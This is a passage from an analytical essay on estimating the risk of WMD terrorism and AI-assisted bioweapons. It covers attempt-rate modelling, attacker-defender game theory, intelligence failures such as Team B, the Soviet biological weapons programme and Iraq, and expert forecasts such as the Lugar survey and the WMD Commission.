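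Righetti argues that people who know AI has improved their chances will be more willing to try, but gives no evidence that the rate of attempts would double. The model's baseline implies a larger increase. PhDs have a laboratory success rate 20 times that of STEM graduates and an attempt rate ten times as high. If expected success explains the whole gap in attempt rates, and the attempt rate follows a power of the success rate, the power is ln 10 / ln 20, or 0.77. An elevenfold rise in graduates' success rate would then raise their attempt rate about sixfold. Applying the same rule to all three groups gives an annual risk of about 3.2%.

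The 3.2% estimate is probably too high, because PhDs may also think of biological weapons more readily than other people do. Comparing STEM graduates with "others" gives a weaker relationship, in which a tenfold increase in success goes with a threefold increase in attempts, and the annual risk is about 1.7%. If attempts don't respond to difficulty at all, the risk is 0.69%. So even with every other factor fixed, the same laboratory results are compatible with any risk from 0.69% to 3.2%.

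The eleven reviewers also disagreed about the scenario. One considered raising the attempt rate but decided this was "too speculative", and two others made a similar point. Another thought attempts would increase in every group, especially among STEM graduates. The subject-matter experts' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.2% to 0.6% a year.

### Skill and persistence

AI might also raise an attacker's chance of success by keeping them interested, because encouraging results give them a reason to continue. In the GovAI model's baseline, half of plotters drop out with each doubling of the time required, and about 1% of STEM graduates who start eventually succeed. If an AI improved nobody's technique but explained each failure well enough that only 30% dropped out with each doubling, the share who last a year would rise from 8% to 28%, and the overall success rate would rise to 2.5%. A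 trial of fixed length would not detect this effect.

Researchers could look for an effect of AI on persistence by paying volunteers a flat fee in advance, letting them leave whenever they liked, and comparing how long they stayed with and without AI. Volunteers doing harmless work have less at stake than plotters, so a terrorism scholar would need to compare their reasons for leaving with those in case files. The scholar would also need to distinguish plotters who became discouraged from those who stopped because they feared arrest, since better laboratory advice would help only the discouraged ones.

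### Attackers and defenders who react to each other

The attempt rate may also change in response to the estimate itself. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended using ordinary risk analysis for terrorism. They argued that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives a useful first indicator of risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from an earthquake or a failing machine in this respect.

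Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can read a risk assessment and change their plans. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look unlikely to work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. An attacker with little knowledge might instead choose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have followed that too.

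Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. An attacker who knows only the two percentages will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

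But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses it. If not, the attacker turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Concentrating on B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The table shows the example in expected deaths and adds the case in which the attacker can test both plans and uses A if both would work.

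| What the attacker can learn first | Chance of an attack | Chance of a successful attack | Deaths if the defender concentrates on B | Deaths if the defender protects against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 100% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 72% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn should protect against both, because the worst result is then 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision, which minimises the worst expected loss across all the attack probabilities the defender can't rule out.

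They also suggest that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker may then decide that some attacks aren't worth trying. Their own numbers don't support this. The chance of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so successful attacks are more common than when the attacker knew nothing. AI may be better at telling a plotter that a plan won't work than at fixing the plan, so attempts could become rarer while the risk rose. A terrorism scholar who counted only attempts might then conclude that the threat had fallen.

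Ezell's side has a good answer to part of the criticism, which is that the usual formula still works if the analyst puts in the right numbers. When the attacker can test B, the probability of an attack using B is 60% and its chance of success is 100%. For A, the figures are 40% and 30%. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, for example with decision trees or game trees. Analysts go wrong when they treat a 60% chance of success as a fixed property of the plan, because it also depends on how much the attacker finds out and how long they are willing to wait for a good opportunity.

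The argument then turned to whether analysts can know enough about attackers to do this. Ezell complained that the critics had only "repackaged" limitations the 2010 article had already identified. The critics' response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), denied that Ezell had answered any of their technical points. Brown and Cox (2011) wrote that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

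Technical experts can often find out what an attacker would learn from an AI model by asking it the same questions, but they can't tell what the attacker would do with the answers. Someone estimating the risk can at least ask the two groups to work out together how often people would attempt attacks under each company policy. If a company blocks questions about viruses, for instance, the terrorism scholar can estimate how many plotters would turn to chemicals, and the chemist can estimate how many of those would succeed. An estimate that includes every virus attack prevented but leaves out the switch to chemicals will overstate the safeguard's benefit.

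### Warnings that suggest a weapon

Experts who warn about a weapon may also draw attention to it. The best-known evidence is a 1999 memorandum attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001 and described it in The Atlantic in 2004. Its author wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were easy to make.

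The memorandum is unusually direct evidence that public statements can affect which weapon a group considers. It is also relevant to the dispute about why attempts are rare, because its author was interested in reports that the weapons were easy to make. But one memorandum can't show how often public statements have this effect, and the author may have been trying to persuade a colleague to support the project. Al-Qaeda's interest in unconventional weapons also predated these warnings, since it had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s.

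An AI company that announces its model could help a novice make a biological weapon sends a similar message. But if the company keeps the danger secret, governments and outside researchers can't check it. A technical expert can say which details would help an attacker, but a terrorism scholar can better judge whether the headline claim alone would attract one. Companies should consult both before publishing, and should avoid stressing how easy it would be to make a weapon when the evidence comes from volunteers in a fully stocked laboratory.

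### The study of Aum Shinrikyo

*Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* brought the two kinds of expertise together. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in 2011. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who had worked on biological defence, wrote it with six others. They included Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer who studies how people join terrorist networks, and Terrance Leighton, a microbiologist. The team interviewed former senior members of the cult, some of them on death row.

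Aum Shinrikyo had the money and intent to make biological weapons, but it failed several times to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax. It then made the sarin that it released in the Tokyo subway. Righetti puts the cult's spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million in today's money, out of a fortune of at least $500 million.

The biological programme had several technical faults, and investigators still can't say exactly how much each contributed to its failure. Drawing on the study, Righetti reports that toxin production plausibly failed because the cult couldn't keep its equipment sterile, and that its attempts at spraying also failed. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain, which is essentially harmless to people.

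Danzig and colleagues also traced the failure to the way the cult worked. Its strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes, but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their own progress. Repeated accidents didn't persuade the leaders to stop. A microbiologist could recognise contamination from an account of the equipment, but would have had more trouble explaining why such a wealthy organisation kept going without correcting it. Someone who knew only the cult's beliefs and finances might have expected the biological attacks to work.

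Difficulty affected which weapon Aum's leaders used but did not weaken their wish to kill. Current AI might well have identified the contamination or the harmless strain. Estimating how much more dangerous a similar group would be today would require a technical expert to judge which faults AI could help correct, and a terrorism scholar to judge whether anyone in the group would dare to tell its leader about them.

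## How intelligence assessments confused weapons capability with intent

Intelligence agencies have overestimated states' weapons because they thought they knew what those states wanted. An outsider might have made the same mistake about Aum Shinrikyo. Agencies have also inferred hostile plans from equipment that had another purpose, even though they employ both engineers and specialists in foreign politics. Three of their assessments can be checked against later discoveries: Soviet strategic forces in 1976, Soviet biological weapons during the Cold War, and Iraq in 2002 and 2003.

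### Team B

In the 1970s, the CIA and other American agencies produced a yearly National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated the Soviet threat and asked for a competing analysis of the same secret data. George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed in 1976. Two outside panels studied technical questions, and a third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The name Team B usually refers to Pipes's panel.

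Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), argued that the official analysts relied too heavily on "hard" data from satellites and listening posts, which showed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not why it wanted them. It said the analysts had filled the gap by mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and, in particular, that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

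The criticism was partly justified. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when the actual number was 1,371. The next year's forecast, also far too low, was explicitly based on the assumption that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent". Assumptions about Soviet aims had earlier contributed to an error in the other direction. In December 1957, the agencies had little information and tended to assume the worst, and they forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four.

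Team B made the same kind of inference, but from a hostile assumption instead of a mild one. One of its papers dealt with Soviet research into finding American missile submarines without using sound. Nobody had seen a working system. The panel reasoned that destroying these submarines was one of Moscow's highest priorities and that the research was expensive, so it found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret, but the threat never appeared. The panel was right that the official forecast of failure over the next ten years was too confident, but it did not seriously consider that the research might not have worked.

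Team B's reasoning about the Backfire bomber was circular. The official view was that the Backfire was meant mainly for targets in Europe and China, and Team B listed good evidence for this: the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, its crews practised refuelling little, and their training flights were short. But Team B then forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and argued that so many, together with another new bomber, would be too many for nearby targets alone. It thus treated an uncertain forecast of capability as evidence of a plan to attack the United States. By early 1984, the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires.

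The panel also inferred intent from capability. It called the reinforcement of Soviet command bunkers "clear evidence" that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. But a country that wanted only to survive a first strike and retaliate would also protect its commanders, so the bunkers were consistent with either aim.

Garthoff, who had once worked on the CIA's estimates, concludes that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. That verdict is too sweeping, given the agencies' record on missiles in the 1960s, but the count of bombers doesn't depend on anyone's sympathies. Garthoff also accepts that nobody can fully settle what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the panel's critique and maintains that mirror-imaging continues to distort American assessments, which may well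 be true. It is useful for a critic to point out that analysts have guessed an opponent's motives, even when the critic's own guess turns out worse.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the technical panels had contributed constructively, with give and take on both sides. The debate over Soviet objectives was less productive. Team B's members described themselves as known for taking a more sombre view of the Soviet threat, and the committee thought this had decided the outcome in advance. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with prestigious outsiders. Measurements could sometimes correct a biased panel on technical questions, but nothing comparable could check opinions about Soviet aims.

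### The Soviet biological weapons programme

While Team B was overrating Soviet bombers, Western governments were missing most of a very large Soviet biological weapons programme. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts it at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. A common explanation is that Western analysts thought biological weapons were of little use and assumed that Moscow agreed. Davis's *Nuclear blindness* (1999) gives a version in which President Nixon, when he ended the American programme in 1969, left the impression that the weapons were uncontrollable and that the United States had never made usable ones, although it had. In this account, governments then came to believe that only a weapon's explosive power mattered.

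If this explanation were complete, American analysts should have taken the Soviet programme seriously for as long as the United States had a large one of its own. At first they did. *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a 1965 article by Lexow and Hoptman in the CIA's internal journal, describes an accepted premise that the American effort would probably have prompted a comparable Soviet one. This reasoning was also mirror-imaging, and its conclusion was correct.

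The analysts' main suspect was Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea, which a former German intelligence officer had named as a test site. Photographs taken in 1957 showed more than 150 buildings, a walled area that looked like laboratories, and five outlying sites with towers. But three things didn't fit:

- The grids for measuring how an agent spread were small, and unlike those at American proving grounds or the Soviet chemical one.
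- There was no sophisticated airstrip or sign of facilities for decontaminating aircraft.
- People apparently lived on a smaller island directly downwind.

Lexow and Hoptman also thought that an advanced programme would have been discovered by then, as the nuclear and chemical ones had been. By 1965 the analysts had moved towards the view that there was "limited BW activity". Smithson confirms that the island was an open-air test site, where the military exposed animals to anthrax, plague and smallpox.

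The analysts assumed that the Soviets would use American methods. They expected a Soviet test range to look like an American one and its commanders to keep people out of areas downwind. They also expected biological work to be as visible as nuclear work, although a weapons laboratory looks much like any other laboratory from above. They can't have been projecting Nixon's view that the weapons were useless, because they made this mistake four years before his decision.

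Davis's explanation fits the 1970s better, but it is hard to separate from a simpler one, that few people were looking. After 1969, governments also moved or retired their specialists, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* cites the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who judged that American intelligence on the subject was thin before 1972 and meagre for the rest of the decade. Governments would therefore have missed much of the programme whatever they believed about its usefulness.

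The belief seems to have influenced officials more than analysts. The 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk gave the West a strong hint that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme, yet a senior British policy official still described the biological threat as nebulous. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, however, stated plainly that Moscow had such a programme. Three years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected, and his account helped to convince governments.

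Smithson reports that by the late 1960s Soviet military leaders considered biological weapons less important because they now had a strong nuclear force. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov then argued for weapons based on the latest biotechnology, and the leadership approved a new programme in 1971. A Western analyst who thought Soviet generals saw little use for biological weapons would have been roughly right in 1968 but badly wrong a few years later. Projection explains part of the failure, but poor intelligence collection and a real change of policy in Moscow explain at least as much.

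The clearest case of mirror-imaging was Soviet. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports from a talk by Leitenberg that Soviet leaders were convinced the United States was secretly breaking the 1972 treaty, because that is what they would have done. An American deception had encouraged this belief. In the 1960s the Army and the FBI used a double agent to suggest that the United States was continuing a vigorous programme, and officials later found they had no credible way to withdraw the story.

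Even the discovery of the factories didn't reveal what they were for. Leitenberg believes that the Soviet Union had no practical way to deliver the agents to American targets, while Davis writes that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. Wellerstein considers several explanations, including bureaucratic momentum, without settling on one. An analyst in 1980 with a complete list of the buildings could have inferred that Moscow wanted biological weapons, but not when or against whom it would use them.

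### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq had also hidden a biological programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Davis, Iraq said it had readied 25 missile warheads with biological agents by the end of 1990. Analysts therefore had good reason to suspect Saddam Hussein a decade later. But the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war ..." about Iraq's unconventional weapons, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The commission reported in 2005 that investigators had found no attempt to restart nuclear weapons production after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no mobile biological plants.

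The nuclear judgment "hinged chiefly" on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, according to the *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, as reproduced by OnTheIssues. The CIA and most other agencies believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. They argued that the alloy and the tight specifications were more than a rocket needed. The government's leading centrifuge specialists, who worked at the Energy Department, disagreed. In their view, the tubes were a poor choice for centrifuges, and Iraq had already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in an artillery rocket.

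Both sides could accept that Iraq might, with enough effort, be capable of turning the tubes into centrifuges, but this capability didn't show that Iraq had ordered them for that purpose. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 relied partly on motive, citing Saddam's personal interest in the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. An analyst already sure that Saddam wanted a bomb would naturally take the tubes for centrifuge parts, and could then cite them as proof that Saddam was building one.

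The estimate recorded the specialists' dissent but gave it little weight. The Energy Department had weakened its position by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. A public version then said that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment and that "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. It did not name the dissenting agencies, so readers could not tell that "some" included the people who knew most about centrifuges. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised this omission in its 2004 inquiry. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush described the tubes as suitable for nuclear weapons production and did not mention the disagreement.

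According to the National Security Archive, both official inquiries traced the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories mainly to an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He had told German intelligence that he had worked on a plant built into trucks, a story he had made up. American analysts received his reports second-hand and could not question him before the war. The commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence branch, which passed the reports on, had not tried to validate him, and that analysts discounted early signs of trouble. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

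Analysts believed Curveball partly because his account was detailed and technically sound. It also had a precedent, since Davis lists mobile production among the aims of the Soviet programme. But a trained engineer who was lying would also describe a plant that could work. If 90% of honest engineers and 60% of dishonest ones would give a technically sound account, an analyst who began with a 50% chance that Curveball was honest should have moved only to 60%. Finding a colleague who had worked at the plant, or checking where Curveball was on the dates he gave, might have settled the matter, while better drawings of the plant would not have helped much.

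In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel studied how American bioweapons analysts worked, including on this case. She found that they concentrated on equipment and materials and gave much less attention to the skills and organisation a weapons programme needs. An analyst who considered these might have asked who trained the crews, or how they kept a fermenter sterile in a truck. In a later essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Vogel warns that AI tools for detecting weapons programmes share this weakness, because they can sort large amounts of recorded data but are poor at judging tacit skill or inferring a state's motives.

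Readers still had trouble learning of the doubts about Curveball. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that two CIA analysts lost their positions after questioning his reliability. One had reported serious doubts from Iraq in 2003. The commission told their story on page 192, after stating that it had found no evidence of politicised intelligence.

The agencies were partly right about Saddam's intent, although they were wrong about what weapons Iraq had. In the report of its post-war weapons search, the CIA (2004) described weapons of mass destruction as one of the tools Saddam had used to advance his ambitions, and concluded that he hoped to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended.

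### Four errors and their signs

These cases contain four errors that a reader can look for in any threat assessment.

| Error | Example | Sign in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring ability from motive | Team B on detecting submarines | The text supports a claim about what an actor has by citing what the actor wants or spends, and explains a missing weapon as hidden but never as failed |
| Inferring motive from ability | Team B on command bunkers | The text gives equipment one purpose without listing others that it would serve equally well |
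| Treating plausibility as evidence | Curveball's mobile laboratories | "Could" or "consistent with" in the body becomes "has" in the conclusion, or several reports lead back to one source |
| Losing a specialist's dissent | The aluminium tubes | The summary says "most" or "some" without saying who disagreed or what they specialise in |

A reader can test for the first two signs of error by crossing out every statement about what the actor wants and checking whether the claim about capability still has support, then crossing out every statement about capability and checking the claim about intent. *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW*, a National Intelligence Estimate from 1950, already treated the Soviet Union's capability for biological and chemical attack and the probability that it would attack as separate questions. A sign of error shows that the evidence given doesn't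 support the stated confidence, but the conclusion may still be true. The CIA's early premise about Soviet biological weapons, for example, was correct despite its weak support.

The same errors arise with terrorists. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel in September 2026, recalls that Osama bin Laden told a journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Bin Laden had also claimed, at a meeting with a Pakistani nuclear scientist, to have fissile material. That claim was almost certainly false, as the group had probably bought radioactive waste instead. Bin Laden's interest in these weapons was real, but it was not evidence that he had any.

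Bergen thinks current fears about AI and pathogens look less like hype because the warnings come from AI company leaders rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, because these leaders know what their models can do but have no special knowledge of attackers.

If experts rated a chatbot's attack plan as feasible and a report on AI misuse then stated in its summary that the model enables attacks, the report would be treating plausibility as evidence.

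### When one can stand in for the other

Analysts can fairly reply that their opponents hide things, and that an agency that refused to infer intent from capability, or capability from intent, would often have nothing to report. Team B argued that raw data are useless without some judgment about the enemy's objectives. A government that waited for direct proof of intent would have had no warning of the Soviet interventions in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. Garthoff notes that American agencies watched Soviet forces gather before both interventions but could not say whether Moscow would commit them.

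Inferring intent from capability is reasonable when the capability is costly and has few innocent uses. Suppose every state with a biological weapons programme has large fermenters, and half the states without one also have them, for making vaccines or beer. Finding fermenters then only doubles the odds of a programme. If every state with a programme also has bombs designed to spread anthrax, but only one in a hundred without a programme does, finding such bombs multiplies the odds by a hundred. Even so, the bombs are evidence that the state intends to have the weapon, and the Soviet case shows that this may reveal little about its use.

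Inferring capability from intent is the weaker inference, because wanting a weapon doesn't give an actor the skill to make it. It is most defensible when the actor has made the weapon before and still has the people, money and time to do so again. On that basis, analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq and keep looking. They went wrong when they used the suspicion to interpret each ambiguous piece of evidence, and then counted that evidence as independent support for it.

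Concealment also raises the question of what to conclude from finding nothing. The answer depends on how likely the agency was to notice a real programme:

Odds after finding nothing = odds before × chance of missing a real programme

If an agency would always find nothing when there was no programme, how much finding nothing should lower suspicion depends on how likely the agency was to detect a real one. If it would detect a real programme nine times in ten, finding nothing cuts the odds that one exists to a tenth of what they were. If it would detect one only twice in ten, the odds fall by just a fifth. Biological work is easy to hide, so Lexow and Hoptman inferred too much from the lack of evidence. Team B made the worse mistake of treating the lack of any sighting as a hint that the submarine detector existed, when finding nothing can leave the odds almost unchanged but can't raise them.

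An inference is also safer when the agency keeps looking for evidence that would overturn it. In 1962, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. They had misjudged Soviet intentions, but reconnaissance flights continued and found the missiles before all of them were in place.

Inferring intent from capability is least reliable for an attacker acting alone with AI. Like the fermenter in the example above, a chatbot that can explain virology is something almost everyone with access wants for a purpose other than making a weapon. Evidence that a particular person has tried to get past a supplier's checks would be a much stronger sign of intent, and it would come from the supplier or the police, not from a test of the model.

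## How surveys and risk models put numbers on WMD terrorism

Governments have also asked people outside the intelligence agencies for numerical estimates of how likely terrorists are to use weapons of mass destruction. Several of these forecasts covered periods that have now ended.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. He published the answers of the 85 who replied in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). They estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, by terrorists or a government; of a "major" biological or chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities"; and of a dirty bomb (which scatters radioactive material) affecting a major part of a city.

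| Attack | Five years: median | Five years: average | Ten years: median | Ten years: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The ten-year chemical median looks like a misprint. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that only 35 of the 80 answers to that question were below 20%, which would put the median at 20% or higher.

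Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of some kind of WMD attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. The questionnaire hadn't asked for a combined figure, and Booker and colleagues say that no combination of the averages or medians produces these numbers. But treating the four risks as independent and combining the medians comes very close:

Five years: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%

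Ten years: 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67%

Lugar warned that nobody could calculate the total this way, because the risks are not independent. If the same conditions make all four attacks more likely, the combined risk could be as low as the risk of a dirty bomb attack alone, which was 25% over five years and 40% over ten. Righetti's literature review omits this caveat and says that experts in the survey "estimated a 50% likelihood" of an attack within five years. An appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a paper that misreports the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States.

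The respondents included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory; Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War; and Amy Smithson, who studies chemical and biological weapons. Hecker was well placed to judge whether terrorists with stolen uranium could build a bomb, but less well placed to judge whether they could make a pathogen. Lugar let people skip questions if they had no informed opinion, but at least 79 of the 85 answered each question about attacks. Booker and colleagues conclude that many of the answers were "nonexpert views". Lugar didn't attribute individual answers, so readers can't tell which came from the people who knew most about each weapon.

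The answers also depended far more on who was answering than on the question. Booker and colleagues estimated individual answers from the published charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation. About 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, roughly three times as many as in the ranges on either side. Many respondents probably wrote 50% because they had no idea, and these answers would have raised the averages.

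According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks had happened by 2024. The chemical question is the most debatable, because al-Qaeda in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, although the explosions caused most of the deaths.

Ten years without a nuclear attack is weak evidence against the average estimate of 29.2%. The chance of no attack was 71% if that estimate was right and 99% if the right number was 1%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by only 1.4 to one. When Booker and colleagues treat the full distribution of answers as a prior and update it on the absence of attacks, the average falls from 29.2% to 23.2%.

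They still call the respondents poor predictors, partly because the five-year averages imply only about a 50% chance of avoiding each kind of attack for fifteen years. That is too harsh, since a forecaster who correctly says 50% will see nothing happen half the time. *Arms Control Wonk (2009)* made a similar mistake when it suggested that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 turned out to be a terrible year. But the four respondents who gave a 100% probability of a nuclear attack within ten years were wrong, since none occurred.

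The absence of all four kinds of attack is somewhat stronger evidence than the absence of any one. If the ten-year averages were right and the risks independent, the chance of no attack of any kind was 20%. If each risk was instead 2%, that chance was 92%. The record therefore favours the 2% estimates over the averages by nearly five to one, or by less if the risks were linked.

### A forecast for the end of 2013

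In 2007, Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. Its nine members, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, came mainly from politics, government and policy research. They interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. Their report, *World at Risk* (2008), concluded that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission considered only nuclear and biological weapons, and thought a biological attack was more likely.

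This estimate was much higher than Lugar's. Combining the survey's five-year medians for nuclear and biological attacks gives 19%, and combining the averages gives 33%. The survey and the commission weren't independent, because Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear terrorism, answered the survey and served on the commission.

The commission gave no calculation. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticizes its report for not explaining how it reached "more likely than not", and *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* calls the forecast "arguably not substantiated". The report did give evidence about attackers, describing the failures of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. It agreed with officials and outside experts that no terrorist group could then carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. It argued that the greater danger was that biologists would become terrorists,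 much as PhDs account for most of the risk in the GovAI model, but it didn't estimate how many might do so. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* cites the forecast as an example of policy warnings made without enough analysis of the adversaries.

To carry out such an attack within five years, a group that lacked the capability would have had to acquire it, decide to use it, and succeed. If those three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 79% for the combined probability to reach 50%. The commission's only precise figures were about the consequences of an attack. It quoted a planning scenario in which an anthrax attack caused 13,208 deaths among people who received no treatment, but the scenario assumes that the attack happens, so it isn't evidence of how likely one is.

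The forecast is also hard to score because it has no definition of "use". Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. At those rates, a five-year period has a 99% chance of at least one incident and an 11% chance of a fatal one. "More likely than not" was therefore much too low or much too high, depending on whether nonfatal incidents counted as use.

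The predicted attack did not happen by the deadline, in the ordinary sense of "weapon of mass destruction" that the commission clearly intended. Nobody carried out a nuclear attack or a biological attack with mass casualties. People did post letters containing ricin to President Obama in 2013. US prosecutors also charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber that year with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American criminal law applies the term to ordinary bombs.

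The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) didn't think the world had acted decisively, though the forecast's defenders could say that such action prevented the attack. In January 2010, the commission repeated the forecast in a report card on the government's progress and gave a failing grade to preparations for a rapid response to biological attack. The following week, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) replied that the commission exaggerated the danger.

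### What biologists and others told a Delphi panel

For *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) questioned 59 experts using a more careful procedure, the Delphi method, which gathers expert judgments over repeated rounds. The team included Gary Ackerman, who later reviewed the GovAI model. The US government had paused funding for some experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous, and wanted to know whether such research could help someone make a weapon.

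The experts' estimates of the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. They disagreed this widely even after seeing one another's reasoning. Biological scientists often gave lower estimates than the other participants.

This difference could have arisen because biologists who have spent years watching experiments fail think an amateur is less likely to succeed, and they are the right people to judge that. But they may also have thought that fewer people would try, and their training gives them no special authority on that question. Self-interest is another possible explanation, since a high estimate of the threat could have led to restrictions on their own research. Readers can't distinguish among these explanations from a single probability for the whole event, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and epidemics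 has the same limitation.

The ten years ended in 2025 without any publicly known large-scale biological attack. One miss means little, because an average estimate of 57.5% leaves a 42.5% chance of no attack, but a run of misses is more informative. Suppose the Lugar survey's combined five-year figure and the commission's forecast were each 50%, and the three outcomes were independent. The chance of all three periods passing without the predicted attack would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.425, or 11%. If the true probability had been 5% each time, that chance would be 86%. The first two forecasts overlap in the periods and events they cover, so the evidence is weaker than the eight-to-one ratio between these results suggests. Still, it is a good reason to lower any similar estimate from a panel of security experts.

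### Bunn, Mueller and the number of obstacles

A model makes its author's assumptions easier to see, but it doesn't necessarily bring analysts closer to agreement. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras finds that analysts' estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism differ widely. The clearest example is Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who reached very different estimates even though both multiplied the probabilities of the steps that terrorists would have to complete.

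Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, published "A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism" in 2006. The model starts with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and how often each tries to get one or the material for it. A group may steal the material, buy it on the black market, or receive it from a state, and each route has its own chance of success. The model multiplies these figures by the chance that the group can produce a working bomb and the chance that it can deliver the bomb. With one set of values that Bunn considered plausible, the probability of an attack within ten years was 29%, or about 3.4% a year.

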